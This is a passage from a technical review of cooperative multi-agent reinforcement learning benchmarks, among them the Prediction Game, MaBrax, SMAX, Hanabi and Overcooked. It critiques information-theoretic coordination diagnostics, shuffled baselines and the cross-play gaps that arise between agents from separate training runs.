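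The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The paper describes how the fixed-policy partners act, but not how their predictions are scored. If these predictions contribute to the shared reward and are often wrong, the team would lose points however well the learning agents played. The new partners also behave differently from any trained teammate, because they keep changing their actions. Pairing agents from two separate training runs would have tested more cleanly whether their conventions were incompatible.

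### Partners that start at a random point

The most informative experiment trained new agents from scratch alongside two fixed-policy partners. Each partner i follows the rule

aᵢ(t) = (i + ⌊t/kᵢ⌋ + φᵢ) mod A,

where t is the time step, A is the number of actions, and kᵢ is how many steps the partner spends on each action. The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod A" means that the partner returns to action 0 after the last one. At the start of each episode, the program draws φᵢ at random from the whole numbers 0 to kᵢ − 1, which changes where the partner begins. In the paper's example, partner 0 has four actions, k = 3 and φ = 1, so it plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and then repeats.

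How well can an agent predict this partner over many episodes?

- A blind agent without memory can only make the same guess at every step. The partner spends equal time on all four actions, so the guess is right 25% of the time.
- An agent that knows only the time step can narrow the partner's action down to three equally likely options, one for each value of φ. It can be right 33% of the time. This is the same limit that random starts place on scripts in StarCraft.
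- An agent that sees the partner's last action but has no memory can predict that the partner will repeat it. This is right in two steps out of three, but the agent can't tell when a change is due.
- An agent with observations and memory can count the repetitions. Once it has identified the partner's place in the cycle, it can predict every later action.

Agents with memory and observations learned to predict the cycles, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. Mutual information between observations and actions, and between memory and actions, was much higher than in the original game.

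This comparison is the paper's main evidence that the problem lies in the task rather than the learning method. Both experiments used the same networks and learning algorithm, so if these had been unable to learn to track a partner, they would have failed here too. The agents could apparently have learned this skill in the original game, but they could earn nearly the full reward through habits alone.

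*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) supports the same explanation with a different set-up. The researchers trained an ordinary recurrent agent to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could decide which job its partner did. It wasn't designed or explicitly rewarded to model partners, yet a simple decoder could read a partner's speeds from its memory. The memory held less of this information if the agent had trained with only one partner, and less still if it couldn't assign jobs. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs.

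Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested "blind" agents, which could still sense their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. With unfamiliar partners, the blind agents produced an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. An agent can apparently learn something about a partner it never sees from the results of its own work.

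However, the Prediction Game experiment changed the training partners and kept the rules the same. Blind play worked with one set of partners and failed with another. The paper's conclusion therefore holds only if "the task" includes the partners, and a benchmark that supplies only rules can't rule out blind play. The learning method may also matter more than the comparison suggests, since other-play, the training method from the lever game, might have discouraged fixed habits even in the original game.

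### Blind agents that control a robot

Tessera and colleagues also trained blind agents on MaBrax, the benchmark with simulated robots. Normally, an agent senses the angles and speeds of its own joints and neighboring joints. They compared normal and blind agents on five robots, with 16 seeds each, and report that blind agents still earned "non-trivial" returns on some of the robots.

An open-loop script for a walking robot could contain a whole gait. Without the time step, a blind agent with no memory can only keep pushing each joint with the same average force, with some random variation. The paper therefore describes MaBrax as having a stronger version of SMAC's flaw.

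A non-trivial return is a much weaker result than the near-perfect scores in the Prediction Game, and it may not require the robot to walk. Some standard tasks with simulated robots include a bonus for staying "alive", which usually means not falling over. If a MaBrax task includes this bonus, a blind team could earn part of its return by keeping the robot upright.

Walking also seems to need less sensing than one might expect. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) gave each joint of a simulated robot a target position that rose and fell in a fixed rhythm, so they could compute every target in advance. This method outscored PPO, the single-agent relative of IPPO, on three of five robots. On the four-legged "ant", it scored 1,235 and PPO scored 796. Sensing was still valuable, since the best learning algorithm they tested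 scored 4,514 on the ant. The fixed-rhythm method also relied on the time step and on a low-level controller that sensed the joints.

It is doubtful that the blind MaBrax agents were following a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that everyone eats and sleeps, but these aren't conventions because people don't choose them. In the Prediction Game, a team that always plays action 2 could just as well have settled on action 3. A robot's agents, by contrast, can't choose which forces will move its body forward, because that depends largely on physics. The MaBrax result is evidence that the task can reward agents that sense nothing, but it doesn't show that they reached an arbitrary agreement.

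### Do conventions count as coordination?

*Remembering the Markov Property*, a position paper, argues that conventions like those in the Prediction Game are a sign of a faulty benchmark. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to prevent brittle conventions by changing the learning algorithm. Tessera and colleagues propose changing the benchmarks instead, so that agents can succeed only by using their observations and remembering what others have done.

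But on David Lewis's account, which *Convention for One Thought* describes as arguably still the standard view, a convention is a way of coordinating. The blind teams fit this description well, because they had to make their actions predictable to one another and did. Hu and colleagues, who developed other-play, also accept that self-play agents can coordinate in purely cooperative games. They regard playing with training partners and playing with strangers as different problems.

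People prepare conventions in advance too. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes players who study written guides or develop shared habits over many games together. Two factory robots that a company trains, sells and repairs as a pair could do the same. If neither robot will ever work with another partner, it doesn't matter to the owner that their convention would fail with one.

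Avoiding conventions can also make an agent a worse partner. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that methods designed to avoid specialised conventions produce agents that fail to coordinate with partners who use such conventions. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), agents instead train partly on examples of a group's behaviour, so they learn the convention the group already follows.

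Ignoring observations can even be an advantage. In their 2026 audit of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues take a milder view than in the position paper, accepting that policies based on conventions may cope better with noisy sensors but may also fail when the task or a partner changes. To examine this, they added noise to the observations in two MPE tasks, and performance fell further in the task where agents' actions depended more on what they observed. They also write that rigid coupling between agents' actions "remains a signature of coordination".

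The blind teams coordinated in the sense that their actions fitted together, but they did this during training. During play, a blind agent without memory cannot respond to anything its teammates do. A high score in the original Prediction Game is therefore good evidence that a team can settle on compatible habits, but no evidence that its members can model a partner. The blind agents' success reveals a fault in the game, because its designers intended it to require modelling. The same score would still be good evidence for someone who only wanted to know whether an algorithm can train a fixed team.

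The position paper's broader claim about benchmarks has less support. Its controlled comparison comes from one small game that the researchers built, and they examined only three existing benchmarks (MaBrax, Hanabi and SMAX). In Hanabi, agents' actions depended strongly on what they observed, so scripts that ignore observations can't explain every high score. All the experiments used IPPO with a separate network for each agent, and the researchers left shared networks and centralised critics to later work.

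Benchmark designers can test both kinds of coordination. Bard and colleagues treat playing well with a prepared team and playing well with strangers as separate goals in Hanabi, and give guidelines for testing each.

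## Which popular benchmarks draw out responses between agents?

Agents may learn to respond to one another even in a task where they could score well without doing so. In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues therefore examined trained teams instead of reasoning from each task's rules. They measured how strongly agents' actions depended on memory, current observations and teammates in 37 scenarios: 16 from Overcooked, 12 from SMAX, five from MaBrax, three from MPE and one from Hanabi.

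In most scenarios, the researchers trained four kinds of team, using IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without recurrent memory. Agents without memory choose each action using only the current observation. The researchers ran 10 random seeds, gave each agent its own network and tuned the training settings for each scenario. They left MAPPO out of the five original Overcooked layouts because every agent there already sees the full state, so a shared critic would add nothing.

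### Dependence measured in bits

The audit's measures build on entropy, which is uncertainty expressed in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In these terms, the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z), is how much Y adds for someone who already knows Z.

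The choice of Z can change the answer completely. Suppose the script team's list in the left-right matching game contains five lefts and five rights. Over all ten steps pooled together, each agent goes left half the time, so each agent's move has 1 bit of uncertainty. One agent's move always reveals the other's, so their mutual information is also 1 bit. If Z includes the time step and the list, it already determines both moves. One agent's move then adds no information about the other's, and the conditional mutual information is 0 bits.

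### The six diagnostics

In the formulas below, i and j are two agents. Oᵢ and Aᵢ are agent i's observation and action at the current step, Pᵢ is its past up to the previous step, T is the number of steps, and J is a team's average return.

- The memory gap is J(with memory) − J(without memory), calculated for pairs of teams that share a seed and a learning algorithm.
- History-action relevance is I(Pᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ). It measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its action beyond what its current observation reveals.
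- Observation-action relevance is I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ), or how much the current observation alone reveals about the action.
- Private information flow from i to j is I(Pᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | Pⱼ, Oⱼ). It measures how much everything agent i has seen and done helps to predict j's action, beyond everything j has seen and done.
- Same-step action coupling is I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ). It measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's at the same moment, beyond what their current observations reveal.
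- Directed action information from i to j is (1/T) Σₜ I(Pᵢ; Aⱼ | Pⱼ). It measures how much i's past helps to predict j's current action beyond j's own past, averaged over the episode.

Tessera and colleagues also divide each information measure by the uncertainty it could have removed, so a normalised score of 0.1 means that the extra information removes 10% of the remaining uncertainty about the action.

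The follower from the matching game illustrates what directed action information measures. Suppose it sees the leader's previous move at the start of each step. At step 2, it copies the side the leader picked at step 1. The follower's own past doesn't predict this move, so the leader's past adds 1 bit. At step 3, it copies the same side again, because the leader keeps each choice for two steps. The follower's own last move already predicts this, so the leader's past adds nothing. The pattern repeats, giving 5 bits over ten steps, or 0.5 bits per step. The script team scores 0 if the analyst compares the same step across many games, because its moves at that step never vary.

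Same-step coupling does not detect the follower's response to the leader. The follower's next move is fully determined by what it has just seen, so the leader's simultaneous move adds 0 bits of information about it.

### From measurements to verdicts

Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high. If two unrelated agents play a ten-step game, each making five left moves and five right moves in random order, the true mutual information is zero. But estimates from a single game average about 0.09 bits, because a few moves will match by luck.

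To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated every measure. Shuffling keeps how often an agent takes each action but destroys the order. They counted a form of dependence as present if the original estimate exceeded the mean of the shuffled ones. They used the highest value for any agent in each team, and counted a scenario as positive if any of the four kinds of team gave a positive result.

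The memory criterion required both that history-action relevance exceed its shuffled baseline and that the memory gap be statistically significant on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between paired teams by size and checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain.

| Suite | Memory improves returns | Teammate's information helps predict actions | Same-step coupling | Dependence on a teammate's past |
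|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original-style maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
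| All scenarios | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Only MPE met every criterion in every scenario. Its three tasks produced different kinds of dependence. In Speaker-Listener, a stationary speaker sees which landmark is the goal and must tell a listener through a narrow message channel. MAPPO teams with memory had their highest directed action information in this task, at over 0.15. In Simple Spread, agents must cover different landmarks without sending messages, and both history-action relevance and private information flow were highest. In Simple Reference, where each agent sees the other's goal and can send richer messages, agents relied least on their history.

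Speaker-Listener is the most convincing case of one agent responding to another, because the listener can learn the goal only from the speaker's messages. If the listener regularly goes to the right landmark when the goal changes, those messages must have guided it.

### What the memory gap measures

History-action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory significantly improved returns in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track past information that brings them no advantage.

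The gap also depends on how well each network trains. An agent can always ignore its memory, so adding memory cannot lower the best possible score. Yet the teams with memory typically earned less in nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, and 220 points less in one of the original kitchens. The zeros for Overcooked therefore don't show that memory would be useless to a better-trained team.

On the StarCraft-style maps, agents may have used memory partly to keep track of their place in a script. Among the nine original-style maps, memory helped most on `2s3z` and `3s5z`, where Ellis and colleagues had found that a script did as well as a full policy in the original benchmark. Memory helped less than a third as much on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `5m_vs_6m` and `6h_vs_8z`, where neither of their algorithms learned a good script. However, the maps also differ in difficulty, and a team that loses most battles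 has less opportunity to benefit from memory.

### Memory in Hanabi

In the audit's only Hanabi scenario, a two-player game, memory added 0.279 points, which was not statistically significant. Memory still seems essential in Hanabi, because players may need a hint several turns after they receive it. Tessera and colleagues attribute the small gain to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of memory.

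Another likely explanation is that the agents didn't need to remember the hints. Bard and colleagues built Hanabi software whose default observation lists what earlier hints revealed about each card, which they acknowledge "removes the memory task". Rutherford and colleagues modeled JaxMARL's Hanabi game on that software. If the audit's agents received such a list, a player told three turns ago that its first card was red could still read this in its current observation. Bard and colleagues also offer a minimal observation without the list, so repeating the comparison with that version would help separate the two explanations.

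Memory could still help a player work out why its partner gave a particular hint when it did. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Hanabi agents that had recurrent memory and whose observations included estimates of their own cards.

Same-step coupling is zero in Hanabi because the rules make players take turns, and a waiting player can only pass. One of the two simultaneous actions is therefore always certain and cannot carry information about the other. Dependence on the partner's past suits this game better as a measure. Its normalised score was about 0.05 for teams with memory and 0.02 for those without.

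### Did redesigning the benchmarks change behaviour?

The test for private information flow was positive in one of the five original Overcooked layouts and in nine of the 11 in OvercookedV2, which hides some information from some of the cooks. Tessera and colleagues treat this rise from 20% to 82% as evidence that their measure works, because it matches what the designers of OvercookedV2 intended. However, the comparison favoured OvercookedV2, because four kinds of team played each of its layouts and any of them could produce a positive result, while only two kinds played the originals.

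The StarCraft-style maps showed no such contrast. The same share of original-style and SMACv2-style maps, 67%, passed the test for private information flow, although one aim of SMACv2 was to make agents depend on what only their teammates could see. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have worked as intended. But there were only three SMACv2-style maps, so a different result on one of them would have changed the rate to 33% or 100%.

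The audit also ran these maps in SMAX, which simplifies StarCraft's battles. Rutherford and colleagues represent units as discs on a flat plane, leave out shields, health regeneration and several unit types, and control the enemy with a different program. They use StarCraft's real sight and attack ranges on every map. Realistic ranges were one of the changes in SMACv2, so even SMAX's original-style maps include part of the redesign. SMAX's scenarios lack SMACv2's option to hide enemies from all but one agent, which was the most direct attempt to make teammates' information matter. The equal rates are therefore weak evidence about SMACv2 itself.

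### A low threshold for dependence

Exceeding the mean of a shuffled baseline is a low bar. In the permutation tests described by Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, the analyst shuffles the data B times and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as large as the original) / (B + 1).

With 99 shuffles and the usual 5% threshold, at most four shuffled results may match or beat the original.

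The difference is large in the ten-step game with unrelated moves. About 21% of such games produce an estimate above the average of 0.09 bits. The highest estimate from four separate games would exceed that average about 60% of the time, compared with 94% if estimates were equally likely to fall above and below it. These are not the audit's error rates, because it used far more data and its four kinds of team were not independent draws, but its rule is biased in the same direction.

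Tessera and colleagues call their procedure conservative because they declare a property absent only if no agent in any kind of team shows it. This rule makes their reports of absence more credible, but it also makes it easier to conclude that a property is present.

Some of the positive results are also tiny. All five original Overcooked layouts passed the test for same-step coupling, which the paper links to "rigid positional conventions" in many scenarios. But their average normalised scores were 0.01 to 0.02, meaning that one cook's action removed at most about 2% of the uncertainty about the other's action at the same step.

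### Shuffling away the clock

Shuffling within an episode also breaks the connection between actions and time. Across many games, the script team has 1 bit of pooled coupling before shuffling and almost none after. If the agents' observations don't include the time step, the team passes the test even though neither agent responds to the other.

A local permutation test avoids this. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the test shuffles data only within groups that share the same value of a confounder, a third factor that may influence both variables. In the matching game, the analyst would swap an agent's move at step 4 with its move at step 4 of another game. The script team no longer passes, because it plays the same moves at step 4 of every game and the swap changes nothing. The follower still passes because its swapped moves no longer fit the leader's.

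Agents' observations can also be a confounder. Ai and Niu note that ordinary shuffling is generally invalid for testing conditional independence, because it breaks the link between the shuffled variable and the conditions the analyst wants to hold fixed. In the audit, the shuffled actions no longer suit what each agent was seeing. Shuffled Hanabi games may even contain steps at which both players move. Ai and Niu show that rescaling each result by its own estimated spread can make ordinary shuffling valid in large samples for certain tests, but the audit didn't use such tests.

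Runge (2017) simulated 1,000 data points in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* and found that complete shuffling made the baseline too low, which would increase false positives. Swapping values only between points with similar conditions gave a much more accurate baseline.

### Why private information flow should be zero

Private information flow has a deeper problem, because its true value is zero for any team whose agents act only on their own information:

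1. Agent j's past and current observation, Pⱼ and Oⱼ, determine the probability of each action it might take.
2. The agent then chooses an action by a random draw that is independent of the draws its teammates make.
3. For someone who knows Pⱼ and Oⱼ, agent i's information cannot improve the prediction, because it affects neither j's probabilities nor j's draw. Hence H(Aⱼ | Pⱼ, Oⱼ) = H(Aⱼ | Pⱼ, Oⱼ, Pᵢ, Oᵢ).
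4. Private information flow is the difference between these two quantities, so it equals zero.

This holds even when private information is vital. The listener in Speaker-Listener depends entirely on what the speaker knows, but it gets that knowledge through messages, which are part of its own observations. The follower in the matching game also scores zero.

Leaving out part of j's history could make an estimate positive, but the shortened histories that Tessera and colleagues used don't explain a positive score. For memoryless agents, they used a limited window of recent observations and actions. These agents act only on their current observation, which the formula includes. For agents with memory, they used the network's hidden state, which is its internal summary of the past. These agents act on their hidden state and current observation, both of which are in the formula. As long as the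 estimator receives all of this information, the true value is still zero.

That leaves estimation error as the likely cause, and the audit's appendix includes a direct check. Memoryless agents cannot use their past, so their history-action relevance should also be zero. The table shows the normalised scores of IPPO teams in four scenarios.

| Scenario | History-action relevance, no memory | History-action relevance, with memory | Private information flow, no memory | Private information flow, with memory |
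|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaBrax ant | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Original Overcooked, cramped room | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Original Overcooked, coordination ring | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OvercookedV2, grounded coordination (simple) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Agents without memory should always score 0, but they appear to use their history more than agents with memory do. The two types of agent had different history inputs, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but this does not explain why the memoryless agents score above 0.

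The estimators that Tessera and colleagues used compare moments when conditions were similar but rarely identical. Suppose one of the ant's agents pushes harder the further the body tilts. At two moments with almost the same tilt, it will push slightly differently, and the other agent's record of the movement may help reveal the difference. The estimator would then count this as private information, although the pushing agent used only its own sense of tilt. The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this, because shuffling also separates the pushes from the tilt.

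Estimates can also be too low. In Hanabi, current observations explained only 10% to 14% of the uncertainty about actions, whereas Tessera and colleagues' 2025 position paper had found a strong dependence. They acknowledge that their estimators are biased in finite samples, especially with long histories or many possible actions. They advise caution with borderline cases, though the ant's score of 0.50 is not one of them.

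These errors undermine the findings that teammates' private information mattered in 26 scenarios and that history influenced actions in all 37. Same-step coupling should likewise be zero for memoryless agents, since their current observations determine the probabilities of both actions. The memory gap is more reliable because it compares the returns that teams earned. Directed action information can be above zero even when measured perfectly, because it leaves out j's current observation, which may show what i has just done.

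The same difficulty affects later work. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) applied four of the diagnostics to trained agents in ALEM, a survival game. Private information flow was 0.314 when several agents shared the world, 0.384 when they also had specialised skills, and 0.609 when the game added tasks that required joint action. The other three measures rose too. Comparing versions of one game is more informative than a single pass or fail, and the paper describes higher scores as stronger statistical dependence. But if the agents choose independently, the true private information flow should be zero in every version, so the rise may reflect changes in what the agents saw or in how hard the dependence was to estimate.

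### Changing what a partner does

Directed action information has a different weakness. Under the audit's decision rule, a score above the baseline indicates "genuine causal influence from past actions", but Tessera and colleagues write later in the same paper that their metrics "quantify statistical dependence rather than causal relationships". The later statement is correct. As Runge notes, inferring a causal link from dependence takes stronger assumptions than ruling one out from independence.

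Directed action information from agent A to agent B can be high even when B ignores A. Suppose a lamp points left or right at random at each step. A moves in the direction the lamp points, while B sees the lamp one step late and moves in the direction it pointed before. B's move always matches A's previous one, so the directed action information from A to B is 1 bit at every step except the first, or an average of 0.9 bits per step over a ten-step game. That is almost twice the follower's score.

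Shortened histories can also make unrelated agents appear dependent. Suppose agent A follows a lamp that repeats left, right, left, right, while agent B follows another that repeats left, left, right, right. An analyst who looks only one step back cannot predict B's next move from B's last move, because left and right are equally likely to follow either one. Adding A's last move shows where both lamps are in their cycles, which determines B's next move. The estimated dependence is therefore 1 bit per step, although neither agent sees the other. It falls to zero when the analyst includes two steps of B's own past.

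Intervening on the partner would remove these ambiguities, and JaxMARL makes this practical. Rutherford and colleagues designed it so that each step takes the current state and a random key, which determines the outcome of any random events in that step. An experimenter can therefore save the game and each agent's memory partway through an episode, then replay from that point twice with the same random draws, once as normal and once with agent A forced to take a different action. In the example of the delayed lamp, B's moves would be the same both times. It is best to force an action that A sometimes takes anyway, because a bizarre one might put B in a situation it never met in training.

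The audit added noise to the agents' observations. This noise affected information about both teammates and the rest of the task, so the results don't show how much the agents relied on one another.

A third replay can measure how much B's response adds to the score. The experimenter forces A's new actions again but makes B repeat its original ones. In the matching game, suppose the leader originally chose left at steps 5 and 6, and the experimenter changes both moves to right. The follower normally copies the new choice at step 6 and earns a point. If it has to repeat its original moves, it goes left and misses the point. The effect at step 7 averages out because the leader makes a new choice then, so the follower's response adds 1 point on average.

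## Does Overcooked test cooperation with unfamiliar partners?

Researchers have widely used Overcooked to test whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met, including people. Gessler and colleagues argue that the original game is a poor test of this because its agents fail with new partners mainly when they face situations they have never seen, and seldom because the two cooks work in incompatible ways.

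### Why researchers pair agents from separate runs

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually train the same method several times with different random seeds and pair agents from different runs. The separate runs stand in for people who reason independently about the same task. Gessler and colleagues consider this a first check, because a method is unlikely to produce good partners for anyone else if its agents from different runs can't work together.

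A stricter test would have several teams write their own versions of the method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) approximated this by varying details of the code. The researchers trained other-play agents on Yokai, a cooperative card game, using 22 versions of the code with eight runs each, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough in self-play. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between those from different versions. At least for this method and game, runs that differ only in their seed seem to be an adequate substitute.

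### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose a researcher trains n pairs of agents on a two-player game. The cross-play matrix has a row and a column for each run, and the entry Mᵢⱼ is the average score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The diagonal entries are self-play scores and the rest are cross-play scores, so

SP = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ

XP = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Mᵢⱼ

gap = SP − XP.

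In this invented example, agents from runs A and B learned to walk clockwise around a kitchen, while agents from run C learned to walk anticlockwise and so get in their way.

| | Second cook from A | Second cook from B | Second cook from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cook from A | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| First cook from B | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| First cook from C | 20 | 20 | 200 |

The self-play average is 200, the cross-play average is (2 × 200 + 4 × 20) / 6 = 80, and the gap is 120. No pair scored 80, so the cross-play average alone would be misleading about how unfamiliar partners perform together.

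A gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also appear when the agents' strategies don't conflict. Suppose one of ten runs learned nothing, so that any team with one of its agents scores 0, while all other teams score 200. The self-play average is 180. The failed run is in 18 of the 90 cross-play entries, which lowers the cross-play average to 160 and leaves a gap of 20. Wolski and colleagues found three noticeably weak runs among the eight for one version of their code, which affect 36 of the 56 cross-play entries.

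Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes: weak policies, unfamiliar states and incompatible conventions. Weak policies are the least interesting of these, and two toy games illustrate the other two.

### The Button Game: failure without disagreement

In the Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice presses one of N buttons, and one of 2N light bulbs comes on where Bob can see it. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't.

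Bob can always win, because an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog, whichever button Alice pressed. But Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play and found that they failed with one another's partners. Each Bob had become used to the buttons his own Alice pressed. For example, if she always presses button 3, he sees only bulbs 6 and 7 during training. An Alice who prefers button 0 will light bulb 0 or 1, and Bob has learned nothing about either. If he guesses "cat" for every unknown bulb, he will be right half the time and average 0 points.

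Another Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw every bulb, learned what each one meant, and scored perfectly with all ten other Alices. Each Alice's favourite button is an arbitrary habit, but Bob doesn't need to share it or even know it in advance.

### The Cat-Dog game: when partners need to agree

The Button Game is a variation on a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Alice again sees a cat or a dog, but now there is a single bulb, which she can turn on without losing points. She can also lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or gives up and gains 0.5.

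The best self-play pairs use the bulb and earn 10 points, but the game does not determine whether "on" should mean cat or dog. The cross-play matrix for ten self-play runs looked like a checkerboard, with about half the pairings earning 10 points and the others losing 10. If "on" meant cat in five runs and dog in the other five, 40 of the 90 cross-play pairings would agree and 50 would not, for an average score of −1.1.

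Practice with more situations would not help, because Bob has already seen the bulb both on and off, and no single interpretation of the bulb is right for every Alice. Strangers can only succeed reliably through what researchers call grounded communication, which conveys information without relying on an agreement. For example, if Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal and they earn 5 points, no matter who trained them.

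Off-belief learning is a training method that finds this solution. Each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been random, so it infers nothing from a lit bulb, but it expects its partner to act sensibly from then on. Agents trained this way removed the barrier and earned 5 points in both self-play and cross-play.

Self-play agents have a large gap in both games, so the gap alone is not enough to identify its cause. Training on a wider range of situations can help distinguish the two explanations, because it should fix the failure in the Button Game but not in the Cat-Dog game.

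### Training Overcooked agents on unfamiliar situations

Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked was more like the Button Game. They had noticed that published agents struggled to work with people even in Cramped Room, a small kitchen where either cook can do every job. When the person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they could still have made soup.

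To test this, the researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play on each of the original five layouts, and another ten with a method they call state augmentation:

1. Play several episodes with every pairing of the ten policies, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each policy in self-play, but start each episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. Repeat both steps ten times during training, with the same total amount of training as the ordinary agents receive.

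During training, an agent encounters kitchens where other pairs have left tasks partly done, but it always plays with its own partner. The researchers then ran 500 episodes with each pairing. A correct delivery earns 20 points.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
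| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding the scores.)

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with, so agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners there. State augmentation nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination, where the agents work in separate areas and have to pass things to each other.

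### Did the gap nearly close?

State augmentation removed 58% of the gap in Counter Circuit, leaving about 2 soups per episode, and 40% in Coordination Ring, leaving about 3.5. Gessler and colleagues conclude that it nearly closes the gap in every layout, which is too strong for these two.

However, the gap in Coordination Ring understates how much the agents improved with unfamiliar partners. Their cross-play score roughly doubled, from 96 to 198, which is close to what ordinary agents scored with their own partners, and no pairing failed completely any more. The gap stayed large partly because self-play improved too, as some of the augmented runs found a faster way of working and scored about 300.

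The remaining gap could have any of the three causes. Gessler and colleagues suggest that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, and that agents using one can't handle the situations the other creates. But two equally good strategies can also clash directly, as when two people try to walk around a table in opposite directions. The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributes to the gap.

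The augmented runs were also not fully independent, because all ten drew their starting states from the same collection. If most of the early policies left onions on the left-hand counter, for example, every run would often start with onions there and might learn to use that counter. The runs could then share a habit without training together. Training two groups of runs with separate collections and pairing agents across the groups would show whether this happened.

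### The gap depends on how agents train

Other researchers have found much larger gaps in the same kitchens. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary self-play agents with IPPO, the same basic algorithm, and found gaps of 190 in Forced Coordination, 246 in Coordination Ring, 126 in Counter Circuit and 66 in Cramped Room. Gessler and colleagues had found a gap of only 2 in Cramped Room. The gap therefore depends on how the agents were trained as well as on the layout, so no single figure shows how hard a kitchen is for unfamiliar partners.

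Kang and colleagues also trained agents with partners that lost points for entering certain states and so had to find detours. This reduced the gaps to 33, 17, 78 and 1, in the same order. The method had the highest cross-play score in all four kitchens and the highest score in all five original layouts in a study with 40 human players. In this case, at least, cross-play scores in the original game correctly predicted which method would work best with people.

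Making agents act more randomly during training can also close the gap. Many algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its choices. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with a bonus far above the usual level, then had each agent always take its most likely action after training. As the bonus increased, cross-play scores caught up with self-play scores.

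This result supports the view that the original kitchens are not very hard for strangers, but it doesn't settle why ordinary agents fail. A partner that acts more randomly creates more varied situations, as state augmentation does. Forkel and colleagues also prove, for an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus makes every run learn the same policy, with no arbitrary preference between equivalent options. The extra randomness may therefore also have removed incompatible conventions.

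Agents may also close the gap and still play poorly. Forkel and colleagues tried a version of the Cat-Dog game in which the team loses 8 points if Alice shows Bob the pet, so a correct guess leaves the team with 2. When the bonus was large enough to close the gap, Alice learned to end the game for 1 point instead, because Bob's guesses were still too random to make showing him the pet worth the lost points.

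### How OvercookedV2 hides information

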